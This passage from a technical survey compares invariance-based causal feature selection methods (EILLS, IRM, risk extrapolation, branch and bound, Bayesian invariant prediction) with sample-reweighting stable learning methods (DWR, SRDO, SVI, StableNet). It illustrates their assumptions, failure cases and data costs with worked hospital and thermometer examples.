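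A very large γ causes a different problem in finite samples. Even a true cause has a small correlation with the residual by chance, so every selected feature adds something to the penalty. In a simulation with 12 features and 300 records in each of two environments, EILLS kept all three causes, one harmless irrelevant feature and no spurious features for γ between 15 and 3,000. Above about 4,000, the penalty outweighed the error term so heavily that EILLS kept only one of the causes.

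In the same simulated system, the coefficients from pooled least squares stayed biased however much data Fan and colleagues generated, while those from EILLS approached the true values. ICP still missed causes with 1,000 records per environment. IRM and anchor regression, which penalizes residuals that the environment can predict, gave estimates close to those from pooled least squares. These two methods had an advantage because Fan and colleagues used the true coefficients to choose their settings, but the comparison covers only one causal system.

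### Searching with binary switches

The penalty jumps as soon as a coefficient becomes nonzero, so adjusting the coefficients gradually can get stuck in a poor solution. Fan and colleagues therefore searched all possible feature sets. With p features there are 2ᵖ sets, which is 1,024 for 10 features and over a billion for 30. They also described a faster approximation that replaces the yes-or-no choice for each feature with a random, nearly binary number and uses gradient descent, but it isn't guaranteed to find the minimum. When Zhang and colleagues tried it in their simulations, it rarely selected any features.

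Zhang and colleagues turned the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their estimator minimizes

pooled error + γ · I(S) + λ · (number of features in S),

where I(S) is their score for changes in coefficients and errors. The last term discourages irrelevant features, such as the phone-number digits in the earlier example.

Each feature j has a binary variable gⱼ, a switch that equals 1 if the feature is in the set and 0 if not. Each environment e has its own coefficients βⱼᵉ. Two groups of constraints connect them, with M and M′ as large constants:

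- −M · gⱼ ≤ βⱼᵉ ≤ M · gⱼ
- −M′ · (1 − gⱼ) ≤ average of Xⱼ × residual in e ≤ M′ · (1 − gⱼ)

If gⱼ = 0, the first constraint forces the coefficient to zero in every environment, and the second allows any realistic correlation. If gⱼ = 1, the coefficient is free but the average product must be zero. These zero products are the normal equations of least squares, so once the switches are set, the only coefficients that satisfy the constraints are those of the separate least-squares fit in each environment.

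The normal equations also make errors easier to compare. A regression's error is normally quadratic in its coefficients, so the squared difference between two errors would involve fourth powers. But for least-squares coefficients, the error equals the average of Y² minus the sum of βⱼ times the average of Xⱼ · Y. With both features in hospital B, this gives 3 − (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) = 0.8, as in the first table of the hospital example. Because this expression is linear in the coefficients, the squared difference is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), and only the switches still make the problem hard.

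Branch and bound handles the switches as follows:

1. Let every switch take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem is convex and quick to solve. Its minimum is a lower bound, because no real feature set can have a smaller objective.
2. Choose a switch and split the problem into two branches, one with the feature and one without. Solve the relaxed problem in each.
3. Keep the best real feature set found so far. If a branch has a lower bound at or above the objective of this set, discard the branch and all the sets in it.
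4. Repeat until no branch remains or the remaining ones could improve the result only slightly.

The optimality gap is the difference between the best objective found and the lowest remaining bound. If the best set has an objective of 2.00 and the lowest bound is 1.95, the gap is 0.05, so no feature set of any size can improve the objective by more than 0.05. Enumeration can give this guarantee only after trying every set.

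The certificate covers only the objective on the available data. Whether the selected features are causes still depends on how the environments differ. When their identification condition holds, Zhang and colleagues show that stopping early raises the bound on the squared error of the coefficients by at most an amount proportional to the gap. With enough data, sufficiently strong causes and a suitable λ, a small enough gap still gives exactly the right set. Their condition is weaker than that of EILLS because a change in either coefficients or errors is enough to rule out a set.

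Branch and bound avoids checking many feature sets, but Zhang and colleagues found in tests that its running time still rose quickly with the number of features. So they also offer coordinate descent, which adds or removes one feature at a time as long as this lowers the objective. It was much faster and gave essentially the same estimates. Coordinate descent doesn't certify how close its answer is to optimal, but branch and bound can start from that answer and compute an optimality gap.

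The larger comparisons, with 10 environments of 500 records each, used coordinate descent. It recovered the causes more accurately than the competing methods as the number of features grew, and it was the fastest method below 50 features. The competing methods were at a disadvantage in these comparisons. EILLS, for example, could search only the 15 features that a preliminary regression ranked highest, and some simulated systems had more than 15 causes.

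Zhang and colleagues also returned to their four-feature example, in which X4 is an effect of Y and responds to Y in the same way in every environment. There the single-model methods found invariant sets much more often than the tests for individual causes did, but they selected more features that were not causes.

### Why the search is hard

Researchers had long suspected that no fast algorithm could find invariant sets in general, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, proved that finding them is NP-hard. If an NP-hard problem had a fast algorithm, so would every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, a conjecture written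 P ≠ NP.

The proof concerns whether any feature set has coefficients that are the same in two environments and not all zero, given the exact variances and covariances in both, with no sampling noise. This question looks easier than estimation. Gu and colleagues showed that an algorithm for it could also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all the clauses.

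A clause with three parts can be satisfied in seven ways, since only one of the eight combinations makes it false. The proof creates a feature for each of these seven ways in each clause, plus one extra feature overall, so a problem with k clauses becomes a regression with 7k + 1 features. In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated and every coefficient equals 1, whichever features the analyst chooses.

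In the second environment, all the coefficients equal 1 only if three rules hold:

- The set includes the extra feature.
- It includes exactly k options.
- No two of its options conflict.

Options conflict if they belong to the same clause or give the same logical variable different values. A set that follows the rules therefore contains one option for each clause, and these consistent options together solve the logic problem. An invariant set exists if and only if the clauses have a solution.

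The number of invariant sets equals the number of logical solutions. Gu and colleagues used this to show that the search stays hard even when the identification condition of EILLS holds and there is at most one invariant set. The search is also still hard when each feature correlates with only a few others, or when every wrong set has clearly different coefficients in the two environments.

If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even approximate coefficients for an invariant formula, even with unlimited data. Finding the best small set of features is also hard in ordinary feature selection, but there the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, predicts reasonably well under mild conditions.

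These results concern the worst case. Branch and bound may solve many real problems quickly, but it is not guaranteed to solve all of them quickly.

### A faster method with a stronger assumption

Gu and colleagues also offered a convex alternative. It adds a penalty to half the pooled error:

½ · pooled error + γ · Σⱼ w(j) · |βⱼ|.

The weight w(j) measures how much the best prediction from feature j alone changes between environments. The analyst computes the weights one feature at a time, then solves a single lasso-type problem.

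In the two-hospital example, X1 has a weight of zero and X2 a positive weight, because only X2's coefficient changes when each feature is used alone. With γ = 0, the method gives the pooled coefficients, 0.71 and 0.29. As γ grows, they move smoothly to about 0.86 and 0.14, then to 1 and 0. If the analyst first scales the features to a pooled variance of 1, the lab reading drops out at γ ≈ 1.8. EILLS instead drops it in a single jump.

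The simple weights work if the causes are uncorrelated in every environment. Suppose Y = X1 + X3 + noise, where both causes have variance 1. If their correlation is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The method then penalizes X1, even though it is a true cause. A more general version bases the weights on groups of up to k features. If k equals the total number of features, this version needs no stronger assumptions than EILLS, but the computation needed for the weights again grows exponentially.

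### Probabilities for feature sets

The methods so far return one set, even when another fits almost as well. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, instead give every feature set a probability. Their method, Bayesian invariant prediction, starts with a prior probability for each set, which represents the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data. For a set z, it then fits one shared model of the target to the pooled data and a separate model in each environment. The updated, or posterior, probability is proportional to

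prior(z) × Π [ density of Y under the shared model ÷ density of Y under the separate model ],

where the product runs over all records. If z is invariant, the two models agree and each ratio is close to 1. If not, the shared model fits worse and the product shrinks as data accumulate.

Suppose each of the two hospitals contributes 100 patients, the priors are equal, the data are normally distributed, and we ignore sampling noise. The product is 1 for {X1}, 0.13 for the empty set, and below 0.00001 for both sets that contain the lab reading. The posterior probabilities are about 88% for {X1} and 12% for the empty set. The lab reading almost certainly does not belong in the model, but with 100 patients per hospital it is still somewhat uncertain whether severity depends on X1 at all. With 500 per hospital, the product for the empty set falls to about 0.00004.

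Wu and colleagues proved that the posterior concentrates on the invariant set if there is only one. If there are several, the formula has no term that favours the one with the smallest error. When the hospitals differ only in their labs, for example, the products for {X1} and the empty set are both close to 1. The result then depends largely on the prior, whereas EILLS would select X1.

Exact computation again requires all 2ᵖ sets. For larger problems, Wu and colleagues use an approximation that gives each feature a separate probability. This takes much less computation but loses information about combinations of features. For example, if two features each have a probability of 50%, this could mean that exactly one belongs in the set, or that either both do or neither does.

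*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) models each feature as either helping to determine the target, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or responding to the target, with a separate coefficient in each environment. It estimates the probability of each role from the data. A feature can count as spurious because it looks like an effect of the target, even if its relation to the target is stable. To keep computation manageable, the fitted model assumes that a spurious feature depends on the other features only through the target. A separate step removes irrelevant features, which fit neither role.

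Two other papers extend EILLS. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (Fu and Jiang, 2026) models a chosen quantile of the target, such as the 90th percentile, instead of its average, to find relations that are stable only among high or low outcomes. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (Jia and Bradic, 2026) uses a prediction model to fill in missing target values and corrects the objective for the resulting bias.

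### Learning a representation instead

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an earlier attempt to find a single invariant model. It was meant for data such as images, where no single pixel is a plausible cause and the useful features are combinations of many inputs. IRM therefore learns a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw inputs into new features, together with a predictor w that uses them. Its objective is to

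minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, provided that w minimizes Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e.

Rᵉ is the error in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. Analysts in different environments who had only the new features would all choose the same predictor.

Suppose that Φ can only select a subset S of the original features, w is linear and the loss is squared error. The best w in environment e is then βᵉ(S), the ordinary least-squares coefficients. A single w can be best in every environment only if βᵉ(S) is the same in all of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that IRM's requirement then reduces to constant coefficients, as in EILLS.

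The full objective is hard to solve because the condition on w is itself an optimization problem in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1. Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it, fixed at 1. The objective becomes

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. With squared error, the slope equals −2 times the average product of the prediction and the residual. In the two-hospital example, only two linear formulas have a slope of zero in both hospitals: X1 with a coefficient of 1, and the formula that predicts the average for everyone. The first has the smaller error, so minimizing error under this condition selects it.

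### How IRM fails

A second lab reading is enough to make IRM choose the wrong representation. Suppose X3 also equals Y plus noise, and the two labs have swapped equipment. X2 has noise variance 1 in hospital A and 4 in B, while X3 has 4 in A and 1 in B. The average of the two readings then has noise variance (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25 in both hospitals. In both, regressing Y on X1 and this average gives coefficients of 5/9 and 4/9, with an error of 0.56. This representation satisfies IRM's condition and predicts better than X1 alone, so IRM selects it. In a third hospital where both readings have noise variance 9, the same coefficients give an error of 1.20, compared with 1 for X1 alone.

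EILLS would penalize this formula. In hospital A, the average product of the residual and X2 is 1/3, and that of the residual and X3 is −1/3. In hospital B, the signs are reversed. IRMv1 multiplies each average by its feature's coefficient and adds the results before squaring. X2 and X3 have equal coefficients, so their terms cancel. EILLS squares each average separately, so they can't cancel.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) proved a general result of this kind for linear classification with normally distributed features. If there are no more environments than spurious features, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's condition and predicts better in training than the best invariant one. If there are more environments, IRM finds the invariant predictor under mild conditions. For nonlinear representations, they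 constructed a predictor that has almost no IRM penalty in the training environments but behaves like an ordinary predictor trained on the pooled data once the data shift enough.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a separate problem in IRMv1, the practical form of the penalty. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, while full IRM allows any function of the representation. In simple problems with two binary features, this difference can lead IRMv1 to a predictor that does worse in new environments than one trained on the pooled data. The failure occurs even with unlimited data, and sampling noise makes it worse.

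### Attempts at repair

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) proposed risk extrapolation (REx) in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Its simpler version adds the variance of the errors across environments to the total error, which favours formulas that predict equally well in all of them. In the original two-hospital example, the only linear formula with equal errors in both hospitals uses X1 alone, with a coefficient of 1.

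Equal errors don't always rule out the lab reading. Suppose hospital A has a cruder lab (u = 4) than hospital B (u = 1), and the patients stay as before. A formula with coefficients of about 0.66 on X1 and 0.125 on X2 has an error of 0.875 in both hospitals. REx ranks this formula above X1 alone, although the formula relies on the lab. IRM in its feature-selection form would reject it, because its coefficients are not the least-squares solution in either hospital. REx also penalizes the true cause if the target's own noise varies between environments. NegDRO, a later method based on equal errors, has a guarantee for finding causal coefficients and can handle hidden confounders, but only if the whole system is linear and environments differ through shifts or noise added to the variables.

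In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) added a penalty on how much information the representation carries. They proved that in some linear classification problems invariance alone is not enough and that the penalty helps. CoCo, a 2024 method, is closer to EILLS. It uses the least-squares condition for each feature, but it optimizes continuous coefficients instead of explicitly choosing features. This avoids enumerating feature subsets, but the objective is still not convex, so an optimizer may stop at the wrong solution.

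## Reweighting samples to make features independent

Invariance methods find unreliable coefficients by comparing them across environments. Stable learning usually has only one dataset, so it can't make this comparison. Instead, it aims to remove a common reason that coefficients change between environments, which is the combination of a slightly wrong model and correlated features.

An incorrect linear model does little harm without correlated features, and vice versa. If the model is correct and the data are plentiful, least squares finds the right coefficients even when the features are correlated. If the features are independent, whatever the model omits can distort only the coefficients of the features involved. When the model is incorrect and the features are correlated, the omission also distorts the coefficients of other features.

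### How correlation magnifies a small error

Shen and colleagues write the target as

Y = β₀ + βᵀX + b(X) + noise,

where b(X) is everything about the features that a linear formula misses. They assume that b(X) always lies between −δ and δ, and that the squares of each record's feature values add up to at most 1. Even with unlimited data, least squares may not find β₀ and β, because it also uses the features to imitate b(X). Let Δ be the resulting error in the coefficients of the features, and ‖Δ‖ its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Two facts limit this length:

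- The imitation ΔᵀX cannot vary more than b(X) does. A quantity between −δ and δ has a variance of at most δ², so Var(ΔᵀX) ≤ δ².
- Let γ² be the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. This is the smallest variance of any weighted sum of the features when the squared weights add up to 1. Therefore Var(ΔᵀX) ≥ γ² · ‖Δ‖².

Together these give ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ/γ. The constant term can be wrong by up to δ, because it absorbs the average of b(X), and by up to another δ/γ, because it compensates for the wrong coefficients. The total error is therefore at most 2δ/γ + δ.

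For two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, γ² equals 1 − ρ. The limit on ‖Δ‖ is δ when the features are uncorrelated and 10δ when their correlation is 0.99.

Errors this large can occur. Suppose two thermometers always differ by exactly 0.1 degrees, and each is equally likely to read higher. The target equals the first reading, X1, plus 0.1 when X1 is higher and minus 0.1 when it is lower. In these data, the omitted part equals X1 − X2, so least squares predicts perfectly with coefficients of 2 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The coefficient error has length √2, which equals δ/γ. If the first thermometer later reads 2 degrees above the second, the prediction will be 1.9 degrees too high, because the omitted part is still only 0.1.

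Shen and colleagues propose weighting the records so that some count more than others in the regression. Weights that reduce the correlations between features replace γ in the bound with a larger value, γ̃. If p features each have a weighted variance of 1 and no weighted correlation exceeds ξ, then γ̃² is at least 1 − (p − 1)ξ. For ten features and correlations of at most 0.02, this lower bound is 0.82. The coefficient error is then roughly proportional to δ, whatever the original correlations were.

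Weights can only emphasize records that exist. They can't help with the thermometers, because no record has the two readings more than 0.1 degrees apart.

### A feature that replaces a missing term

Even an uncorrelated feature can take over the role of something the model omits. Let S be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Y = S + S². A second feature, V, is 0 or 1 and equals S² with probability 0.9. V has no effect on Y and adds nothing to the prediction once we know S. An analyst who regresses Y on S and V, without a squared term, gets

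prediction = 0.18 + S + 0.766 · V.

S and V are uncorrelated, because V equals 1 just as often when S is −1 as when S is 1. But V correlates with the omitted S². V's coefficient is the covariance of V and S², 0.178, divided by the variance of V, 0.232.

In the training data, including V lowers the error from 0.222 to 0.086. In another environment, V might equal S² with a probability of only 0.1. Y still depends on S in the same way, so this is pure covariate shift, but the least-squares formula now adds 0.766 mostly in the wrong cases.

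| Formula | Error if V = S² with probability 0.9 | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on S and V | 0.086 | 0.379 | 0.672 |
| Same, with V's coefficient set to 0 and the constant refitted | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Least squares is better wherever that probability is above about 0.71. As with the lab reading in the two-hospital example, dropping V helps only if future environments may differ a lot from the training data. Unlike the lab reading, V would drop out by itself if the analyst added S² to the regression, because the formula would then be exactly right everywhere. Stable learning is for cases where the analyst doesn't know which term is missing.

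### Two algorithms for finding the weights

Decorrelated weighted regression (DWR), the algorithm of Kuang and colleagues, searches for weights that remove the covariances between features. If record i has weight Wᵢ, the weighted covariance of features j and k is

Cⱼₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ Xᵢⱼ Xᵢₖ − [(1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ Xᵢⱼ] · [(1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ Xᵢₖ].

The decorrelation loss is the sum of the squares of Cⱼₖ over all pairs of features. DWR minimizes the weighted regression error, Σᵢ Wᵢ (Yᵢ − βᵀXᵢ)², while keeping this loss below a chosen limit. It also limits the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, as the lasso does. The weights cannot be negative, their average must be close to 1, and the average of their squares must stay below a limit. Many sets of weights remove the covariances equally well, and the limit on the squares favours the more even ones. The condition on the average rules out setting every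 weight to zero, which would satisfy all the other requirements.

The algorithm alternates between weights and coefficients:

1. Give every record a weight of 1 and every feature a coefficient of 0.
2. Keep the coefficients fixed and improve the weights by gradient descent.
3. Keep the weights fixed and improve the coefficients in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops falling.

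As a side effect, DWR can lower its objective by giving less weight to records it predicts badly. The weights then depend partly on the target, but the theory behind the method assumes they depend only on the features.

A more serious limitation is that zero covariance does not imply independence. In the three-value example, S and V are uncorrelated, so the decorrelation loss is zero with equal weights, and the basic version of DWR does nothing to weaken the link between V and S². Kuang and colleagues let the analyst add squares and higher powers of the features to the loss. Adding S² would solve the problem here, but an analyst who suspected a squared term could also put it in the regression.

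The sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO), from Shen and colleagues, aims at full independence:

1. Create an artificial dataset of the same size. Fill each column with values drawn at random from the same column of the real data, separately for each column. Every feature keeps its own distribution, but the links between features disappear.
2. Label the artificial records 1 and the real records 0. Train a classifier to estimate p(x), the probability that a record with features x is artificial.
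3. Give each real record the weight p(x)/(1 − p(x)), then divide all the weights by their average.
4. Use these weights in an ordinary weighted regression.

The ratio in step 3 estimates how much more common a combination of values would be if the features were independent. This is the table for the three-value example, assuming a perfect classifier:

| Values | Share of real data | Share of artificial data | Weight |
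|---|---|---|---|
| S = −1 or 1, V = 1 | 60.0% | 42.2% | 0.70 |
| S = −1 or 1, V = 0 | 6.7% | 24.4% | 3.67 |
| S = 0, V = 1 | 3.3% | 21.1% | 6.33 |
| S = 0, V = 0 | 30.0% | 12.2% | 0.41 |

The weights are large where V differs from S² and small where they agree. In the weighted data, V is independent of S, and weighted least squares gives it a coefficient of exactly 0. The prediction becomes S + 2/3, and the error is 0.222 whether V equals S² with probability 0.9 or 0.1.

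With real data, the classifier has to estimate these ratios for combinations of many features, and most of these combinations occur once or never. SRDO can remove dependence that DWR misses, but the accuracy of its weights depends on how accurate the classifier is.

### Which features keep a coefficient

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, explained both algorithms as a form of feature selection. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set S of features for which

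E[Y | S] = E[Y | X].

The average of Y given the features in the set equals its average given all the features. In the three-value example, the set contains only S. A feature that affects the spread of Y but not its average is not in the set.

Their main theorem concerns weights that depend only on the features and make them all independent. With such weights and unlimited data, every feature outside the minimal stable variable set gets a coefficient of zero. The argument is short:

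1. Weights based on the features change how often each combination of features counts, but not the average of Y for a given combination.
2. When features are independent, the coefficient of each one is its own covariance with Y divided by its variance.
3. For a feature outside the set, the average of Y depends only on the features in the set, and the weighted data contain no link between those features and this one. Its covariance with Y is therefore zero.

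Nothing in the argument requires Y to depend linearly on the features, even though the fitted regression is linear.

The theorem for features inside the set is weaker. For each of them, some set of independence weights gives a nonzero coefficient, but others may give zero. If Y were S² instead of S + S², S would get a coefficient of zero whenever the values −1 and 1 counted equally, even though Y depends only on S. Weighting 1 more than −1 would make the coefficient nonzero. Xu and colleagues consider such failures very rare. An exact zero is a coincidence, but a nearly U-shaped relation can produce a coefficient small enough to overlook.

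Both results assume a strictly positive density, which means that every combination of the features' possible values can occur. The three-value example meets this condition because V sometimes differs from S². If V always equalled S², no record would have S = 0 and V = 1, and no weights could make the two independent. The condition also ensures that there is only one minimal stable variable set. If two features were exact copies, there could be more than one, because a minimal set could include either copy. Ordinary datasets often break the condition, for example by recording both age and year of birth.

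The same paper proved that, under covariate shift, a set of features allows the best possible predictions in new environments if and only if it contains the minimal stable variable set. The full set of features also contains it, so a model flexible enough to learn the true average of Y given the features from unlimited data would gain nothing from dropping the others. The smaller set helps only when the model is too simple or there is too little data. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022) therefore used a deliberately misspecified model in all their simulations in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, because ordinary least squares would otherwise find the stable features without help.

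"Stable" here also depends on the assumption that only the distribution of the features will change. The definition uses averages in the training data, so in either hospital the stable set includes the lab reading, an anti-causal feature, as well as the cause.

Xu and colleagues split the bound on the squared coefficient error into two main parts. One comes from fitting the regression to a finite sample of n records and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The other comes from imperfect weights, and more records reduce it only if they improve the weights. DWR is more prone to this second error because it removes only linear correlation.

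### What the weights cost

Uneven weights waste data. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted dataset:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

If the weights average 1, the effective sample size is n divided by the average squared weight. In the three-value example, the average squared weight is 2.58, so the effective sample size is 39% of n, or about 390 for 1,000 records. The rare records with S = 0 and V = 1 make up 3.3% of the data but contribute more than half of the 2.58, so a few unusual values of Y among them could noticeably change the fitted formula.

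Shen and colleagues included this cost in their error bound. With noise of standard deviation σ in the target, the total error in the coefficients is of the order of

δ/γ̃ + σ/(γ̃ · √n_eff).

Reweighting usually reduces the first term, the bias from using the wrong model, by raising γ̃. It can increase the second term, the effect of random noise, by lowering n_eff. More data reduce only the second term, so reweighting suits large datasets better than small ones. In one of the paper's simulations, SRDO estimated the coefficients slightly less accurately than least squares with 500 records, and more accurately with 2,000.

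The cost rises steeply with correlation. Suppose two features have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the weights make them independent without changing the distribution of either, as SRDO intends. The average squared weight is then

(1 − ρ²) / √(1 − 4ρ²).

| Correlation | Effective sample size, as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 71% |
| 0.49 | 26% |
| 0.5 or more | falls towards 0 as n grows |

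At a correlation of 0.5, the average squared weight becomes infinite, because the extreme combinations that independence requires are too rare in the data. The normal distribution still satisfies the condition of the theorem, since its density is positive everywhere. Positive density therefore guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that an analyst can use them. The finite-sample result of Xu and colleagues also requires bounded features and weights. Other weights keep the average square finite by concentrating on records near the centre of the data, but they ignore the extremes.

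Extra features shrink the remaining sample further. With five pairs of features, each pair independent of the others and with a correlation of 0.4 between its two features, the shares of the sample that remain for each pair multiply, leaving only 19%.

### Keeping more of the data

Some of this loss is unnecessary if the aim is only to remove unstable features. An unstable feature gets a zero coefficient once it is independent of the stable features taken together. The stable features may remain correlated with one another, and in practice they are often strongly correlated. *Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020) therefore groups features by how stable their correlations are and removes correlations only between groups. In the example with five pairs, if each pair formed a group, all the weights could stay at 1 and no data would be lost.

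An analyst with only one dataset can't use the method, because finding which correlations are stable requires feature data from several environments. The method doesn't need the target values, so a hospital network could use patient records from other sites before anyone had assessed how ill those patients were.

Leaving correlations in place also gives up some protection. In the thermometer example, the target depends on both readings, so both count as stable features. If a method puts them in one group, it doesn't remove their correlation, and the coefficients of 2 and −1 remain. Decorrelating features between groups but not within them is safe only if the correlations within each group will persist.

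Sparse variable independence (SVI), the method of Yu and colleagues, needs only one dataset. It combines reweighting with a penalty on the number of features, and with this penalty even imperfect weights may be good enough. Their theorem gives a condition under which the lasso selects exactly the stable features with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow. The condition comes from regressing each unstable feature on all the stable ones. Each coefficient is multiplied by 1 if that stable feature raises Y and by −1 if it lowers Y, and the results must add up to a number safely between −1 and 1 for every unstable feature. Suppose an unstable feature has a coefficient of 0.6 on each of two stable features that both raise Y. The sum is 1.2, so the condition fails. Weights that reduce each coefficient to 0.3 bring the sum to 0.6, which is enough, although the features are still dependent.

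The theorem also assumes that the omitted nonlinear term is uncorrelated with the linear part of the model, and the result holds only if that includes the unstable features. The three-value example violates this assumption because V correlates with S². A lasso with a light penalty would keep V in that example unless the weights first removed the correlation.

The linear version of SVI works in rounds:

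1. Find weights that reduce the covariances between all pairs of features, as in DWR.
2. Fit a sparse regression to the weighted data. It multiplies each feature by a random gate between 0 and 1 and penalizes the expected number of open gates. This gives each feature j a value μⱼ, which serves as its estimated probability of being stable.
3. Multiply the covariance of each pair in the decorrelation loss by 1 − μⱼμₖ, and find new weights.
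4. Repeat, then keep the features with μⱼ above a threshold and fit a final model to those alone.

If two features both have μ = 0.9, the factor is 0.19, so the algorithm largely leaves their correlation in place. For a pair with values of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is 0.91, and the algorithm still decorrelates them. In simulations where stable features had correlations of 0.9 with one another, DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the records, while SVI's was far larger.

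If SVI's first round gives an unstable feature a high μ, the next round does less to decorrelate it from the stable ones, which could reinforce the mistake. Yu and colleagues have no proof that the rounds converge to the right features, although they did in the simulations. The nonlinear version uses SRDO and doesn't repeat the rounds, because it is hard to shuffle columns while preserving only chosen correlations.

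*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) takes a simpler approach that works with existing algorithms. Repeated runs give somewhat different weights, for example because SRDO shuffles the columns at random each time. The method averages each record's weight across several runs and uses the averages in the regression.

An average of valid weights may not make the features independent, but it can still give unstable features a coefficient of zero. Suppose every set of weights gives the unstable feature V a mean of zero and makes it independent of the stable features. Then the weighted average of V times any function of the stable features is zero under each set. It is also zero under the averaged weights, because a weighted average is linear in the weights. V is therefore uncorrelated with both the stable features and whatever the model omits, so its coefficient is zero.

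Averaging also makes the weights more even. Suppose that in the three-value example each run adds a random error of variance 1 to the ideal weights. The average squared weight rises from 2.58 to 3.58, and the effective sample size falls to 28% of n. Averaging ten runs with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to 0.1 and raises the effective sample size to 37%. More runs can't raise it above 39%, the effective sample size with the ideal weights. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the runs share because they use the same records.

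### Deep networks

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) introduced StableNet, which reweights images to make the features learned by a neural network independent. It uses learned features because making the raw pixels independent would be pointless. If most training photographs of dogs show them in water, for example, the few that show dogs on land should get more weight. To detect nonlinear dependence, StableNet passes each learned feature through several random cosine functions, then minimizes the weighted covariances between the results. Training alternates between updating the network with the current sample weights and updating the sample weights with the network's current features. Each update uses only a small batch of images, so StableNet also stores running averages of earlier features and sample weights to represent the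 rest of the data. The sample weights aren't needed after training. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the network was trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. When one training style had five times as many images as each of the others, StableNet's average accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 72.9% for the same network without reweighting and 76.1% for the best competing method. With the usual, more balanced training data, it reached 84.7%, slightly below the best competitor's 85.2%. The theorem of Xu and colleagues doesn't explain these gains, because it assumes fixed features and a linear regression. A network's features change during training, and a single feature may respond to both the dog and the water, in which case reweighting the images can't separate them.

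## Where reweighting and invariance choose different features

Stable learning and invariance methods both look for features whose relation to the target will hold in new environments. They make different assumptions about what can change, so they sometimes select different features from the same data.

| | Stable learning | Invariance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Environment labels | Not needed | Needed, for at least two environments |
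| Shift allowed | Covariate shift only | Any change that leaves the target's own mechanism alone |
| Anti-causal features | Must be absent; otherwise they stay in if they improve the prediction | Drop out if their relation to the target changes between the known environments |
| Hidden confounders | Must be absent; otherwise their influence stays in the coefficients | Must be absent in the basic versions; otherwise often no set passes |
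| Overlap of the data | Every combination of feature values must be possible | Not needed if the relation is linear |
| Meaning of "stable" | Needed to predict the average of the target given all features | Part of a set whose relation to the target is the same in every environment |

Stable learning needs overlap because reweighting can't add records that are missing from the data. Xu and colleagues also assume that features can take the same values in new environments as in the training data. A linear invariance method can compare coefficients between two hospitals even if one treats only children and the other only adults, but tests that compare whole distributions need feature values that occur in both hospitals.

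Hidden confounders can bias stable learning without the method revealing it. In the earlier example with X = U + noise and Y = X + U + noise, least squares gives X a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1 when U has variance 1. If all the variables are normally distributed, weights that depend only on X leave the coefficient at 1.5. An invariance method doesn't find the real effect either, but if the variance of U differs between environments, it rejects {X}, so the analyst can tell that something is wrong.

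### The two hospitals

In the two-hospital example, X1 causes the severity Y, which in turn affects the lab reading X2. If all quantities are normally distributed, the average severity in hospital A for given values of X1 and X2 is exactly 0.5 · X1 + 0.5 · X2. Weights that depend only on the features don't change this average, so weighted least squares still gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5. Reweighting therefore keeps the lab reading, while invariance methods that compare A with B drop it.

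X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.58 in hospital A, above the limit of 0.5, so reweighting to make them fully independent would also eliminate almost the entire effective sample. The reweighted data would still produce the same formula.

Merging the two hospitals' records without labels leaves the lab reading in the minimal stable variable set, because average severity still depends on it. The average for a given record is then X1 + c · (X2 − X1), where c lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and depends on how likely such a record is to come from A.

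The methods disagree because stable learning assumes covariate shift, and a change of lab equipment violates that assumption. The typical model of Xu and colleagues is Y = f(S) + noise, where the noise is independent of every feature. The lab reading doesn't fit this model because it contains the noise in Y. If hospitals differed only in their patients, covariate shift would hold, and EILLS would keep the lab reading too.

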